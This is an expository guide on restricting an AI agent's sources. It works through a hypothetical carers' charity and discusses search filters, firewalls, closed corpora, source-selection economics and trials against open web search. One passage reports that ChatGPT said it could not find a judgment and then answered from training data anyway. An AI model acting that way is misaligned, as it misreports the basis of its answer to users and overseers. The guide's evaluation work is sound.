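Once the record and the unit are settled, the builder has to make the agent comply. The four common ways to do this differ most in how small a unit they can handle and in what can bypass them.

| Means | What applies the rule | Smallest practical unit | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | The model | Anything the builder can describe | The model may not comply |
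| Filter in the search tool | The supplier's software | A domain, or a path with some suppliers | Covers only that tool |
| Network rule | A firewall around the agent | Usually a domain | Misses searches run on a supplier's servers |
| Closed corpus | The process that loads documents | A document or passage | Unapproved text gets in if loading goes wrong |

### What an instruction achieves

Writing the list into the prompt takes a minute and works with any model. To measure its effect, Einarsson and colleagues put the same 287 questions to Gemini 3 Pro, the Google model behind their service, with two versions of the prompt. One followed the service's normal style and included its list of trusted domains. The other was identical except that it left out the section on source selection. Of the 574 requests, 549 produced an answer, 275 with the list and 274 without. The researchers followed each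 redirecting link to its final page and counted a citation as on the list if its host matched a listed domain or was a subdomain of one.

With the list, 21% of 1,183 citations were to listed domains, compared with 12% of 1,330 without it. The instruction nearly doubled the share, but about four in five citations still went to unlisted domains. It also slightly reduced the number of citations per answer, from about 4.9 to 4.3.

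Einarsson and colleagues conclude that a prompt influences which sources a model retrieves but does not control them. Their evidence supports this for the kind of prompt they tested, which asked the model to prefer the listed domains but did not forbid others. A strict prohibition or a different model might have done better. The researchers also measured compliance, not quality, and a page off the list may be sound. Still, a builder who needs every answer to come from approved sources could not rely on this method, since four-fifths of the citations came from other sources.

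In its ordinary answers, the service never cited RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster, and drew heavily on Útvarp Saga, a station that reviewers flagged more than any other outlet. In the experiment, RÚV received 50 citations in each version and Útvarp Saga only 10. The audiences of the cited outlets also leaned further right in the ordinary answers, where the margin of right-leaning over left-leaning readers was about 17 percentage points above the population's. In the experiment, that margin matched the population's almost exactly.

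Both runs used the same model, questions and search plug-in, and nearly the same prompt. But the experiment required the model to return its citations in a fixed format, while the service extracts them from the reference list in an ordinary answer, and the runs were a few days apart. The study cannot separate these causes, and some of the difference may come from how the researchers recorded citations. Whatever the cause, a builder who checks which sources an agent uses should check the finished system, and check again after changing its output format.

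A source filter is only an instruction if the model has to attach it to each search. *Domain and publish date filters for Web Search on AgentCore*, an AWS post about Amazon's search tool for agents, gives the example of a software company with 200 customers, each with its own approved sources. The sample code puts a customer's list in the prompt and tells the model to attach it to every search. The post warns that this "isn't hard enforcement", because the model could leave the list out. The builder can enforce the list by having ordinary code attach it, or by setting it in the tool's configuration, where the model cannot change it.

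### Filters in search tools

This kind of filter works before any results reach the model. Suppliers' filters look alike but follow different rules. The table compares those from OpenAI, Anthropic, AWS and Parallel, a company that sells web search for AI agents. The AWS limits took effect in August 2026, according to AWS's *Web Search in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore adds domain and published date filtering* (2026).

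| Supplier | Maximum entries | Does a domain cover its subdomains? | Can an entry name a path? | Can one request both allow and block? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 100 allowed or 100 blocked | Yes | No rule given | The text offers one or the other; a code example uses both |
| Anthropic | None stated, but a long list can cause an error | Yes | In search, but not in page fetching | No |
| AWS | 100 in each list | No rule given in the announcements | No rule given in the announcements | Yes |
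| Parallel | 200 in total | Yes | Yes, except in its "turbo" mode | Yes |

Small differences in matching rules can change which sites an entry admits. Under Anthropic's rules, "www.gov.uk" admits the central government site and excludes the county councils. Parallel's software removes a leading "www." before matching, so the same entry becomes "gov.uk" and, on the stated rules, admits every council. Adding a path would not fully solve this, because Parallel also applies paths to subdomains. Blocking the councils one by one would not work either, because Britain has more than 300 of them and the two lists together hold 200 entries.

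Paths also cause trouble in the Midshire case. In Anthropic's search tool, the entry "midshirecarers.example/support" allows only the support pages. But agents often have a second tool for opening full pages, where an entry with a path never matches any address. So the builder has to allow the whole domain in that tool before the agent can open support pages. The agent could then follow a link from an approved page to the benefits section and read the outdated earnings limit. The builder can avoid this by turning off page fetching and relying on the text in the search results.

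AWS's tool lets an administrator and a builder each list domains to allow or block. It searches only domains that both have allowed, and blocks any domain that either has blocked. If the administrator allows sites A, B and C and the builder allows B, C and D for a particular search, the search covers B and C. The Midshire charity could therefore set one list for the whole agent and narrow it to GOV.UK for questions about benefit rates. However, the tool gives no error message when it drops a domain such as D, so a misspelt entry may simply reduce the results. The tool also discards any result whose domain it cannot identify, which is the safer choice for an approved list.

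None of the four suppliers' filtering rules covers redirects, in which an approved address sends the visitor on to another site. The false address that hijackers got into Scopus worked this way. *Inside Claude Code's Web Tools* (2025), an independent analysis of Anthropic's coding agent, describes a cautious design: the page-fetching tool follows redirects within the same host but reports those to a different host without following them. A builder whose own code fetches pages can copy that design. A builder using a supplier's tool has to set up a redirect and test whether the tool follows it.

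Testing matters because a filter can also fail without anyone noticing. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Web_search filters.blocked_domains appears to be ignored in some cases*, a developer reported that blocked domains had appeared among the sources in 13 of 213 tests. Someone who replied could not reproduce the fault, and the developer did not see it again in two or three later runs, so the post is weak evidence about OpenAI's filter. It still shows that OpenAI's list of every address the model consulted is useful, because the developer would not have seen the problem without it.

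A filtering rule can also be dropped when one program passes a request to another. LiteLLM, which lets one program use many suppliers, accepts a general setting for filtering by domain, but its documentation for AWS searches, from before AWS's August update, listed that setting as ignored. A builder could have filled in the allowlist correctly and still had an agent that searched the open web.

Parallel advises against filtering unless it is "absolutely necessary", because a filter can exclude relevant pages. It suggests stating a preference in the search request instead. This is reasonable for general research, where missing a relevant page is worse than retrieving a mediocre one. But the Icelandic experiment shows that a stated preference may achieve little, which is a problem when it matters which sources the agent uses, as it does for a benefits helpline.

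### Network rules

A filter covers only the tool it belongs to, so an agent that can also run code or open a browser may reach the web by another route. A firewall covers those routes together by checking each connection the agent tries to make and refusing any to a host not on the list. GitHub's *Network Permissions* describes such a firewall for coding agents. Each entry covers the domain's subdomains, blocked domains take precedence over allowed ones, and the firewall logs all network activity. If an approved page redirects to another host, the agent has to make a new connection, which the firewall can refuse.

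The firewall can usually filter only by host, because web traffic is encrypted, including the rest of the address. It cannot, for example, allow midshirecarers.example/support while blocking midshirecarers.example/benefits. GitHub's firewall can filter by path if the builder lets it decrypt the traffic. Filtering by path matters more on sites where anyone can publish. Allowing github.com admits the public files of every GitHub user, while a rule with a path can admit only one organisation's.

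Network rules also cannot filter the results of Anthropic's search tool. Anthropic runs the search on its own servers and passes the results to the model there, so the builder's firewall can check only the connection to Anthropic, not the sites the results come from. An agent with a strict firewall and an unfiltered search tool can therefore still read text from anywhere on the web. The builder needs both a firewall and a search filter, with lists drawn from the same publisher records so that they stay consistent.

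### Closed corpora

An agent with a closed corpus can search only that curated collection, not the web. When the Icelandic service answered from its own archive, it could cite nothing else. Approval can apply to something as small as a passage, so the news site whose addresses all look alike is no longer a problem, as long as a person or program sorts its articles before they go in.

The loading software then enforces the rule, and it can make the same mistakes. A program that follows a redirect while copying pages can store an impostor's text under the approved publisher's name. The software should compare the final address with the publisher's record and hold back anything that doesn't match. It should also store the record's identifier with each passage, so that staff can find all of a publisher's passages if they later withdraw its approval.

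A closed corpus is probably the best choice for the Midshire agent. The agent needs 34 support pages, the GOV.UK guidance on carers' benefits and perhaps a few hundred more pages, and software can copy them again every night. An agent that answers questions about this morning's news would need live search with a filter, and a firewall if it can run code.

Before launch, the charity's staff can try to break whichever enforcement method it chooses. They can ask questions whose best-known answers are on unapproved sites, request a page from the refused benefits section, and set up a test address that redirects elsewhere. They should then check both the answers and the log of sources, since an agent may consult a page without citing it.

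## Deciding how many sources to admit

The Midshire charity has limited review time and limited space in the model's input, so it needs a way to decide when to stop adding sources. Database researchers faced the same decision when they combined listings from hundreds of websites, and some of them calculated when to stop.

### Gain, cost and marginal gain

The gain from a set of sources is the value of the results it produces, such as the number of questions answered correctly. The cost covers buying, checking and processing the sources. A source's marginal gain is the gain with that source minus the gain without it, so it depends on what is already in the set. *Less is More*, by Dong, Saha and Srivastava, proposed choosing the set with the highest profit, which is gain minus cost. This requires measuring gain and cost in the same unit.

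In a test on 894 online bookshops that together listed 1,265 computer science books, the largest shop listed 86% of the books, and the two largest together listed 96%. Ten shops brought the total to 1,250, but finding the last 15 books took another 527 shops.

Adding shops could also make the results worse. The shops disagreed about who had written the books, giving an average of four different author lists per book. Dong and colleagues checked the title pages of 100 books, then had the shops vote on the authors, adding shops from most to least accurate. The vote produced 93 correct lists with 583 shops, but only 78 with all 894. Giving more weight to accurate shops raised the number of correct lists from all 894 shops only to 80.

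A smaller example in the paper shows how this happens. Suppose one source is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time, on questions with two possible answers. If all three vote, the two weaker sources win whenever they agree. They correct the strong source in 3.6% of cases (0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6) but wrongly overrule it in 14.4% (0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4), so accuracy falls from 90% to 79.2%.

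Choosing the shops carefully worked much better than adding them in order of accuracy. The researchers' program estimated that 26 shops would produce 97 correct lists. If a correct list is worth 1 and a shop costs 0.1, the estimated profit is 94.4. Adding shops in order of accuracy and stopping at the best point gave a profit of 32.2, partly because many of the most accurate shops listed very few books.

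Dong and colleagues also designed a voting method that accounts for common errors, and proved that adding a source never lowers its accuracy if the sources are independent and reasonably good. Real websites don't meet these conditions, and on data from bookshops and flight-information sites, the method's results gradually worsened as the researchers added the sources that their program had rejected.

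Using every source can also lower performance when the sources are training data. *Scalable Goal-Oriented Source Selection* (Singh and Pradhan, 2026) used monthly spending records from a British government office to predict which payments would be large. Training on all 19 files gave a score of 0.715 out of 1, the best single file gave 0.736, and a chosen set of seven gave 0.745. One of the 19 files contained only small payments, and a model trained on it alone scored zero.

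### Sources that change

The bookshop study treated each source as fixed. *Characterizing and Selecting Fresh Data Sources* (Rekatsinas, Dong and Srivastava, 2014) extended the calculation to sources that change, using past updates to predict a set's future quality. It also distinguished several kinds of quality that a single score would hide.

Suppose Midshire has 100 services for carers, and a collection has 90 entries about them. Sixty entries are up to date, 20 give old details of services that still exist, and 10 describe services that have closed. These invented figures give the following results.

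| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Entries for existing services, including outdated ones, divided by all existing services | 80 of 100, or 80% |
| Local freshness | Up-to-date entries divided by all entries | 60 of 90, or 67% |
| Global freshness | Up-to-date entries divided by all existing services | 60 of 100, or 60% |
| Accuracy | Up-to-date entries divided by all existing services plus the closed ones still listed | 60 of 110, or 55% |

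A selector who looked only at coverage would greatly overrate this collection. The measures can also move in opposite directions. As Rekatsinas and colleagues combined 43 sources of American business listings, coverage rose while local freshness fell slightly, by less than one percentage point. Some frequently updated sources were not fresh because they kept adding businesses without removing those that had closed.

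### Why an exact answer is impractical

With four candidate sources, a person could compare all 16 possible sets, but with 894 sources, the number of sets has 270 digits. When sources differ in cost, the selection problem is NP-complete, so no known method is both fast and exact in every case.

A greedy method is a shortcut that keeps adding whichever source raises profit most. Dong and colleagues give an example where it fails to find the most profitable set. One source is 80% accurate and costs 5, while seven others are each 70% accurate and cost 1. The greedy method picks the expensive source first because it has the highest profit on its own, then adds five cheap ones, for a profit of 86.2. Using only the seven cheap sources gives a profit of 89.2.

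Their remedy, GRASP, picks at random from the best few candidates at each step, then tries removing or swapping sources, and repeats the process many times. Rekatsinas and colleagues used a faster search that adds or removes one source at a time. For coverage and global freshness, they could guarantee a result within a fixed factor of the best, because a source never adds more to a large set than to a smaller set inside it. Local freshness lacks this property. In their tests on business listings, the greedy method's worst result was 53.7% below the best profit that any method found, compared with 10.6% for the faster search. GRASP found the best set more often than either, but its worst result was as bad as the greedy method's.

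A charity with a dozen candidates can add sources greedily and then check whether removing or swapping any of them helps, but estimating how much each source adds is harder. In *Data Source Selection for Information Integration in Big Data Era*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2016) count the true answers that a source is expected to add to those already available, and divide by its cost. In their example, seven sources give the headquarters of five companies. One source is expected to provide 3.40 true answers on its own, but to add only 0.84 once another source is in the set.

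Part of that 0.84 comes from placing Google's headquarters in Los Angeles, an answer to which the method assigns a 26% probability. The method gives partial credit for a doubtful answer and subtracts nothing if the answer is wrong. That may suit a database that stores several possible values, but an agent can harm a carer by giving a wrong answer, so the agent's calculation should include a penalty for errors.

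### A worked example

In this invented example, the charity considers four sources in order. For each source, it counts only the questions that the agent could not answer from earlier sources. A sound answer adds 1 point, declining to answer adds 0, an answer that rests on a bad source subtracts 5, and reviewing a source subtracts 20. The bad-source rate is the share of a source's new answers that rest on wrong or outdated material.

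| Source | New answers | Bad-source rate | Sound answers | Bad answers | Net value | Net value if a bad answer costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official guidance | 400 | 1% | 396 | 4 | 356 | 336 |
| National charity | 100 | 2% | 98 | 2 | 68 | 58 |
| Local news site | 60 | 10% | 54 | 6 | 4 | −26 |
| Benefits blog | 80 | 20% | 64 | 16 | −36 | −116 |

For the news site, the 54 sound answers add 54, the six bad ones subtract 30 and the review subtracts 20, for a net gain of 4. The blog answers more new questions than the news site but has a net loss of 36, so the charity should leave it out.

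Before counting the work of review, a source breaks even at a bad-source rate of one in six (about 17%), because five sound answers then offset each bad one. Counting that work lowers the limit, especially for small sources. The news site has to stay below one in nine (about 11%), while the official guidance could reach almost 16%. A source that adds fewer than 20 answers is not worth reviewing, even if every answer is sound.

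If the harm from a bad answer is set at 10 instead of 5, the news site's score falls from 4 to minus 26, while the official guidance and the national charity remain clearly worthwhile. The charity would therefore need a careful estimate of that harm only when deciding whether to admit the news site. It can base the estimate on what happens to users, such as a carer having to repay benefits after relying on the wrong earnings limit.

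Splitting a source can also change the result. Suppose 14 of the blog's 16 bad answers come from its section on benefit rates, which covers 30 questions. The rest of the blog would answer 50 questions, two of them badly, giving it a net value of 18. Rekatsinas and colleagues allow for this by treating parts of a source as separate candidates.

### What the example leaves out

The example counts new answers but leaves out any harm to old ones. A new source can push a good passage out of the model's input. If the national charity's pages turned just 12 (3%) of the official guidance's sound answers into bad ones, the agent would lose 72, more than the 68 the charity's pages contribute.

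*BM25 Wins at Scale* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how a growing collection affects retrieval, using 500 questions about a fictional company. The relevant documents stayed the same while the collection grew from 1,144 documents to 511,959. Scores out of 100 fell from 74.7 to 50.5 for keyword search, from 58.1 to 29.9 for search by similarity of meaning, and from 77.4 to 30.7 for an agent that looked through the files itself. The first doubling of the collection lowered the keyword search score by only 3.3 points, so growth is much less of a risk for a small collection like Midshire's.

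These additions were mostly background material, so they had little chance to help. In *Less LLM, More Documents*, Ning, Kong and colleagues (2025) instead expanded a general web collection in steps of about 22 million documents, any of which could bring in new answers. The first step let models answer 16.2% to 20.6% of the questions they had got wrong without retrieval, and the second added only 2.8 to 4.4 percentage points. After four or five steps, further improvements were usually too small to distinguish from chance. The gains came from finding more passages that contained the answer.

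The two studies are consistent, since a larger collection helps while it adds missing answers, but the extra competition matters more as fewer answers are missing. The charity can rerun its old questions whenever it adds a source to see which effect is larger. The next section covers how much of users' demand a real approved collection can meet.

Copying is another problem, because sources that repeat one another add less than they seem to. *Finding Quality in Quantity* (Rekatsinas, Dong and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of two independent sources that cover 60% and 70% of a subject. Together they cover 88%, since only 12% (0.4 × 0.3) is missing from both. If everything in the smaller source also appears in the larger, they cover 70%.

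Copies can also make a wrong answer more persuasive. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 models conflicting facts from invented sources. The models generally preferred governments and newspapers to individuals and social media. But when the same social media user's claim appeared twice, all of them favoured it over the government's. Telling the models to judge credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original preference.

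That experiment used older models that had to choose an answer without reasoning first, so a current agent may do better. Even so, three pages that copied the £196 earnings limit could outweigh one official page with £204. The charity can reduce the risk by removing near-copies before they reach the model.

The example also treats all bad answers as equally harmful. If one of the official guidance's four bad answers counted as minus 500, perhaps because it concerned a medicine, the source's value would fall from 356 to minus 139. The calculation can also undervalue good answers. A page about what to do when a carer collapses might answer only three questions a year and score too low to be admitted, although one of those answers could save a life. The charity should handle such questions separately, with sources chosen for them and a direct way to reach a person.

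Finally, the charity would have to estimate the bad-source rates from small samples. If a selector checks 30 of the news site's answers and finds three bad ones, the estimate is 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 2% and 27%. The site's net value could then be between about 32 and minus 55. Checking more answers would narrow the range, but the extra work could easily outweigh the site's expected net value of 4.

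### Tiers of trust

The charity could sort sources into two tiers instead of simply admitting or rejecting each one in advance. The agent would always search the first tier, which would hold official guidance and the approved local pages. The second tier would hold advice from other charities, and the software would open it only if the first had no answer. The agent would then tell the user that the answer came from a less closely checked source. This also limits displacement, because the agent does not retrieve second-tier pages for questions that the first tier answers.

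Software has to enforce the order of the tiers, since Schuster and colleagues' results suggest that labelling a source as official is not enough. It also has to detect when the first tier has failed, because a passage about the right benefit could stop the search too early even if it does not answer the question.

A builder can also let the agent decide when to open another tier. *When Knowledge Is Not Free* tested this with tiers based on how hard sources are to access, at costs of 0, 1 and 4. No fixed selection rule was best in every case, and larger budgets did not reliably improve answers. On one set of general questions, an agent using the small model Qwen3-8B scored 49.9 at an average cost of 0.5, while the best fixed rule scored 45.2 with a budget of 15. An agent using a similar-sized Llama model scored 46.8 but spent 13.5. Each test had only 100 questions, so the differences in score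 could be due to chance, but the two agents' spending differed greatly. A builder who gives an agent this choice should therefore check how often it leaves the first tier.

A service can also weight sources by reliability instead of sorting them into fixed tiers. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) adds a source reliability score to the usual relevance ranking. Its test collection has 120 health documents, ten of them deliberately misleading, which is too few to show what weights another service should use.

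*A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (2025) describes a system that, after each question, updates the usefulness and reliability scores of the sources whose documents it used. The system doesn't need error rates set in advance, but a source could earn a high score on common, easy questions and then be wrong about a rare one.

### Admission on request

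Libraries have also tried patron-driven acquisition, in which the catalogue lists books the library does not yet own, and the library buys a book only once a reader uses it.

The University of Iowa began a one-year e-book trial in 2009. According to *Patron-Driven Acquisition of E-Books Satisfies Users' Needs*, it started with 19,000 titles and later adjusted the number to curb spending. *Give 'Em What They Want* reports a total of 12,000 catalogue records, which the library had filtered with its existing buying profile and other limits. Readers got immediate access, and no librarian approved the individual purchases. The study analysed 850 books bought this way, about 7% of the titles on offer, and found the method useful for meeting readers' needs and building the collection.

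Buying books before readers request them can waste a lot of money. Ward and Richardson's *Use and Cost Analysis of E-Books* found that many e-books chosen by librarians received little or no use. However, some librarians worried that buying on request would leave collections unbalanced, since today's readers do not represent everyone the library should serve.

The Midshire charity could keep a similar list of candidates whose identity and scope it had already checked. If the agent declined several questions that one candidate might answer, a selector would fully review that candidate. The charity would avoid spending 20 on a source nobody needed. Unlike Iowa's readers, the first few users would have to wait, so the agent should give them the helpline number in the meantime.

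The full review has to come before admission, because requests measure demand, not accuracy. In the worked example, the benefits blog would attract 80 requests and the local news site 60, although admitting the blog would do more harm than good. A publisher could also inflate its count by sending in questions that only its own site answers. Some of the most serious questions come up too rarely to trigger a review, so the charity should find sources for those before anyone asks.

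## Testing the approved collection against open web search

The Midshire charity's calculation used invented error rates. A real charity would have to measure its own, which it can do before launch by asking the agent the same questions twice, once with the approved collection and once with open web search. Einarsson and colleagues ran this kind of trial on the Icelandic EU information service. Their reviewers scored each answer and also judged its sources, a step most comparisons of AI tools leave out.

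### Setting up the trial

The charity has 50 questions from its helpline log, but its selectors used them to choose sources. Testing on the same questions would overstate coverage, so the charity needs a set the selectors haven't seen, preferably a larger one. If the agent answers half of 50 questions, the true share of questions it can answer could plausibly be from 36% to 64%. With 287 questions, the number in the Icelandic trial, the range narrows to 44% to 56%.

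A log will probably contain too few questions that rest on a false premise, such as "Now that the earnings limit has gone, can I work full time?", and too few that have no answer in the collection. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) reports high rates of unsupported claims in response to false-premise questions that people had drafted by hand. Wang and colleagues included 20 unanswerable questions in their test of a fictional company's files, and made sure that the files held about five documents per question that looked relevant but did not contain the answer. Without such decoys, a model can pass simply because the search returns nothing.

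Both routes should use the same model and, as far as possible, the same instructions. In the Icelandic trial, the corpus prompt told the model to say so if the articles did not contain enough information, but the web search prompt did not. This may explain some of the difference in how often the model declined to answer.

Scoring works best in two passes. Reviewers first read the answers with the citations hidden, so they can't tell which route produced them, then open and judge each cited source. They should use the same list of faults for both routes: untrustworthy, irrelevant, outdated, or not supporting the claim. The charity should also save a copy of every web page the agent cites, since a page may change before a reviewer opens it.

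### The Icelandic trial

The University of Iceland was preparing to reopen its service before a referendum, set for 29 August 2026, on whether to resume talks about joining the EU. The corpus was the service's expert-written archive from 2011 to 2013. The service had no current users, so the researchers had a Gemini model write 287 questions based on material that a fact-checking project had gathered from the referendum debate.

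The system answered every question by both routes, which gave 574 answers. Five social science students with a background in European affairs reviewed 449 of them, 262 from the corpus and 187 from web search, for about €10 an answer. They marked each answer against seven yes-or-no criteria and flagged any cited source they thought unfit. Some answers went to more than one reviewer, so there were 551 evaluations.

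Answers from web search addressed the question in 91.5% of evaluations, compared with 48.5% for answers from the corpus. Reviewers saw both answers to 179 of the questions. Only the web search answer addressed the question in 82 of these cases, and only the corpus answer did in 8.

The gap came much more from missing articles than from the quality of the writing. An answer that says the archive has nothing on a subject also tends to fail the criteria for accuracy and readiness to publish, which lowers the corpus's score on those too. Einarsson and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only the evaluations in which the reviewer thought the answer had addressed the question.

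| Share of evaluations meeting the criterion | Web, all | Corpus, all | Web, answered only | Corpus, answered only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factually accurate | 81% | 71% | 85% | 89% |
| Reads well in Icelandic | 79% | 85% | 81% | 92% |
| Publishable after minor edits | 67% | 52% | 72% | 87% |

Among answered questions, the small difference in accuracy could be due to chance, but the corpus clearly led on readiness to publish. It also led on source relevance, 78% to 65%. This comparison somewhat favors the corpus, because the corpus route answered only questions that an expert had already written about, and those may have been easier. It would be fairer to compare only the questions that both routes answered.

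The corpus did not provide an answer in 55% of evaluations of questions about historical context, where one might expect an archive to be strong. This was nearly as high as the rate for questions about competing positions in the current debate (59%). A selector who guessed coverage from the age and subject of the articles would probably have misjudged how well the corpus covered historical context.

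### Flagged sources

Reviewers flagged at least one source in 65 of the 187 web answers (35%) and in 16 of the 262 corpus answers (6%). These rates are not directly comparable because the reviewers applied different tests. They could flag a web page as untrustworthy or irrelevant. Editors had already vetted the corpus articles, so reviewers could flag those only as outdated, and the 6% does not count irrelevant ones.

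The number of sources also affects how often an answer is flagged. Web answers cited 5.8 sources on average, any of which could be flagged. Reviewers flagged about 10% of individual web citations. Many of the corpus answers included a statement that the archive lacked the information, which gave reviewers less to object to.

Of the 110 flags on web sources, 87 were for untrustworthiness, and the reviewers' comments mostly concerned the type of source: partisan outlets, opinion pieces, and news reports cited where the original document was available. Reviewers flagged 27% of the citations to one broadcaster that openly opposes the EU, and more than half of those to one tabloid-style site. Whether a source was suitable also depended on the claim it supported. One reviewer flagged a page cited as evidence for a fact, but noted that the same page was appropriate in an answer about public debate.

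A reader could not easily have spotted the answers with flagged sources. A model writes equally smooth prose from an opinion blog and from an official report, and the search has already picked pages that fit the question. Web answers with a flagged source addressed the question in 90% of cases, compared with 93% for the others, and were free of invented claims in 84%, compared with 92%. The flagged answers did slightly worse on all four measures of this kind, and with only 65 of them, a modest difference could easily have gone undetected. Einarsson and colleagues therefore go a little too far when they conclude that fluency and fit reveal nothing about the sources. Reviewers also rated the flagged answers lower overall, judging 47% of them publishable, compared with 81% of the rest.

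Only 82 of the 449 answers had a second reviewer, because the researchers preferred to cover more answers first. On those 82, reviewers agreed about whether the answer addressed the question 66% of the time, which is low for the criterion behind the main result. That much disagreement is unlikely to explain a gap of 43 percentage points, but it makes the exact percentages doubtful. The flags have even less support, since two reviewers each flagged a source in only six answers. For the Midshire trial, it would be better to have two people review every answer to 150 questions than to have one person review the answers to 300.

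### Scoring a refusal

Of the corpus answers that failed to address the question, 87% included a statement that the material was insufficient. The reviewers' form counted these answers as failures, but Einarsson and colleagues point out that acknowledging insufficient material is close to what a public service should want, because the alternative is a confident guess.

Whether the agent was right to decline depends on what the collection contains. If no approved source covers weekend care in a particular village, the agent should say so, and the charity has found a gap to fill. If the answer is on page three of an approved leaflet, the refusal is unjustified and the search is at fault. The person who prepares the questions should record in advance whether the collection can answer each one, so that reviewers can count justified and unjustified refusals separately.

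The charity also needs a combined score. It can reuse its earlier scale, which gives 1 for a sound answer, 0 for declining and minus 5 for a bad answer. The result for the Icelandic percentages is less obvious than the gap between 91.5% and 48.5% suggests.

| Per 100 questions | Web search | Corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate answers | 78 | 43 |
| Inaccurate answers | 14 | 5 |
| Question not answered | 8 | 52 |
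| Score if an inaccurate answer costs 1 | 64 | 38 |
| Score if an inaccurate answer costs 5 | 8 | 18 |

The corpus scores higher than web search once the penalty for an inaccurate answer exceeds about 4. But that threshold depends on the accuracy figures of 85% and 89%, a difference too small for the trial to establish reliably. If both routes were 87% accurate, web search would score higher until the penalty reached almost 7. The score also treats every error as equally harmful, and a refusal may not be worth exactly 0. For example, a refusal that tells a carer the helpline is open until five is more useful than one that only says "I don't know".

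Scorers also have to decide how to treat an answer that a tool gives after reporting that it could not find a source. In Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), a comparison of AI tools for legal research, ChatGPT sometimes reported that it could not find a judgment and then answered from its training data, which often earned partial credit. Partial credit seems fair when a lawyer will check the point anyway. But the Midshire agent is supposed to answer only from approved sources, so its reviewers should record such an answer as a breach even when it is correct.

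Agents may be worse than simpler systems at declining to answer. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, models that received one set of search results declined when the evidence was missing, but an agent that kept searching the files was more likely to give an unsupported answer. A builder who turns a chatbot into an agent should therefore test it again on the unanswerable questions.

### Licensed collections in law and medicine

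Lawyers and doctors already pay for AI tools that search specialist or licensed collections, and several teams have compared these tools with general models. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites two often-repeated findings, that legal research tools gave false or unsupported information on 17% to 33% of queries and that general models did so at least 58% of the time. The lower figures come from Ho's *Legal RAG Hallucinations*, the first preregistered test of such tools. Some suppliers had promised "hallucination-free" citations. But the two findings come from separate studies, so the gap between them does not measure the effect of a licensed collection.

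In July 2025, Vals AI compared three legal tools with ChatGPT using web search on 200 questions about American law. Lawyers and law librarians scored the answers without knowing which product had written them. Where the products gave a response, the legal tools averaged 80% for accuracy, the same as ChatGPT. The legal tools scored six points higher for citing relevant and valid sources. ChatGPT beat them on sources in only one category, questions that needed the most recent material, which the legal tools' databases may not yet have held. Vals AI has customers among the companies it tested, and suppliers could withdraw before publication. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted that none of the market leaders took part.

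Two of those leaders did badly in *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026). Researchers at Stanford asked 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance law in the American states. Westlaw's AI survey tool got 58% right and Lexis+ AI got 64%, on a test where always answering yes would have scored 50%. Westlaw's tool reported 596 provisions that were not in the answer key, while Lexis+ AI found only 29% of the provisions that were. STARA, which some of the team had helped to build, scored 83%. It keeps each provision together with its definitions, cross-references and place in the statute. The results show that tools for searching the same body of law can differ by 25 points in accuracy, but the test did not include open web search, so it cannot show whether licensed text is better than the web.

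The answer key, which government lawyers had spent months compiling, had gaps. Correcting it raised STARA's score to 92%, but Afane and colleagues checked the key mainly where STARA had disagreed with it, so the new score is not comparable with the other tools' scores. The charity can keep its own scores comparable by rechecking its key whenever an answer from either route contradicts it.

Medical comparisons have produced conflicting results. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 American physicians compared OpenEvidence, a specialist clinical tool, with Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, all with web search. They judged pairs of answers to 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence. OpenEvidence led on all five measures. Its share of wins exceeded its share of losses by 25 percentage points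 on accuracy and 39 on source quality.

The lead on source quality is weaker evidence for curation than it appears, because physicians in the main analysis read answers without citations and could rate only the impression the text gave of its sources. A smaller group who saw citations gave similar results. OpenEvidence also supplied the questions and ran the survey, and only 1.2% of the 12,000 physicians it emailed completed the evaluation. On questions from HealthBench, a separate public test, OpenEvidence's lead in accuracy fell to 14 points.

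In *AI-enabled clinical decision support in breast cancer care* (Freudenberg, Knitza and colleagues, 2026), seven German specialists ranked treatment plans for 20 fictitious patients. They put ChatGPT-5 Thinking first in 135 of 140 rankings, ahead of OpenEvidence and Prof. Valmed, which is certified in Europe as a medical device. ChatGPT's answers averaged 927 words, more than twice the length of either rival's. The researchers removed all citations to hide which system wrote each answer, which also removed the main advantage of a tool built on vetted literature. The article does not state whether ChatGPT could search the web, so its reasoning may have contributed more to the result than its sources.

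Feng and colleagues discuss another study, in which general models beat specialist tools, including OpenEvidence, on questions from an organisation's ChatGPT service. In the study where OpenEvidence won, the questions came from its own users. The two studies differed in many other ways, but a charity offered a supplier's test results should still ask where the questions came from, and then run its own tests.

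These comparisons provide some evidence that curation improves sources, but no consistent evidence that it makes answers more accurate. Answers drawn from a respected collection still need to be checked. *Commit or Abstain?* mentions that in October 2026 an American court was reviewing filings whose author had taken statements from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

### When the text is sound and the answer is not

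Das and colleagues examined eight systems that answered from source texts beyond dispute, either the EU's data protection regulation or Luxembourg's civil code. Depending on the system and the text, between 8% and 48% of answers contained at least one claim that the evidence contradicted or did not support. Most of these answers had only one such claim. The worst results came from systems using a small, old model, Llama 3.1 8B.

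The search method affected the error rate even when the model and text stayed the same. GPT-5 made an unsupported or contradicted claim in 20% of its answers about the regulation when it received passages from a keyword search, and in 36% when the search compared meanings. On the civil code, the figures were 8% and 22%. With older models, the search that compared meanings sometimes did better, so a builder has to test the specific combination of model and search method. Questions in the style of legal experts also tended to produce fewer errors than questions in the style of ordinary citizens, which is a reason for the charity to keep its callers' own wording.

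When Ning and colleagues expanded their web collection, they also tried adding documents in a different order that lowered the average quality of the text. Accuracy fell, although adding documents still allowed smaller models to catch up with larger ones. This suggests that the quality of documents added to fill a gap in a curated corpus can also affect answers to other questions.

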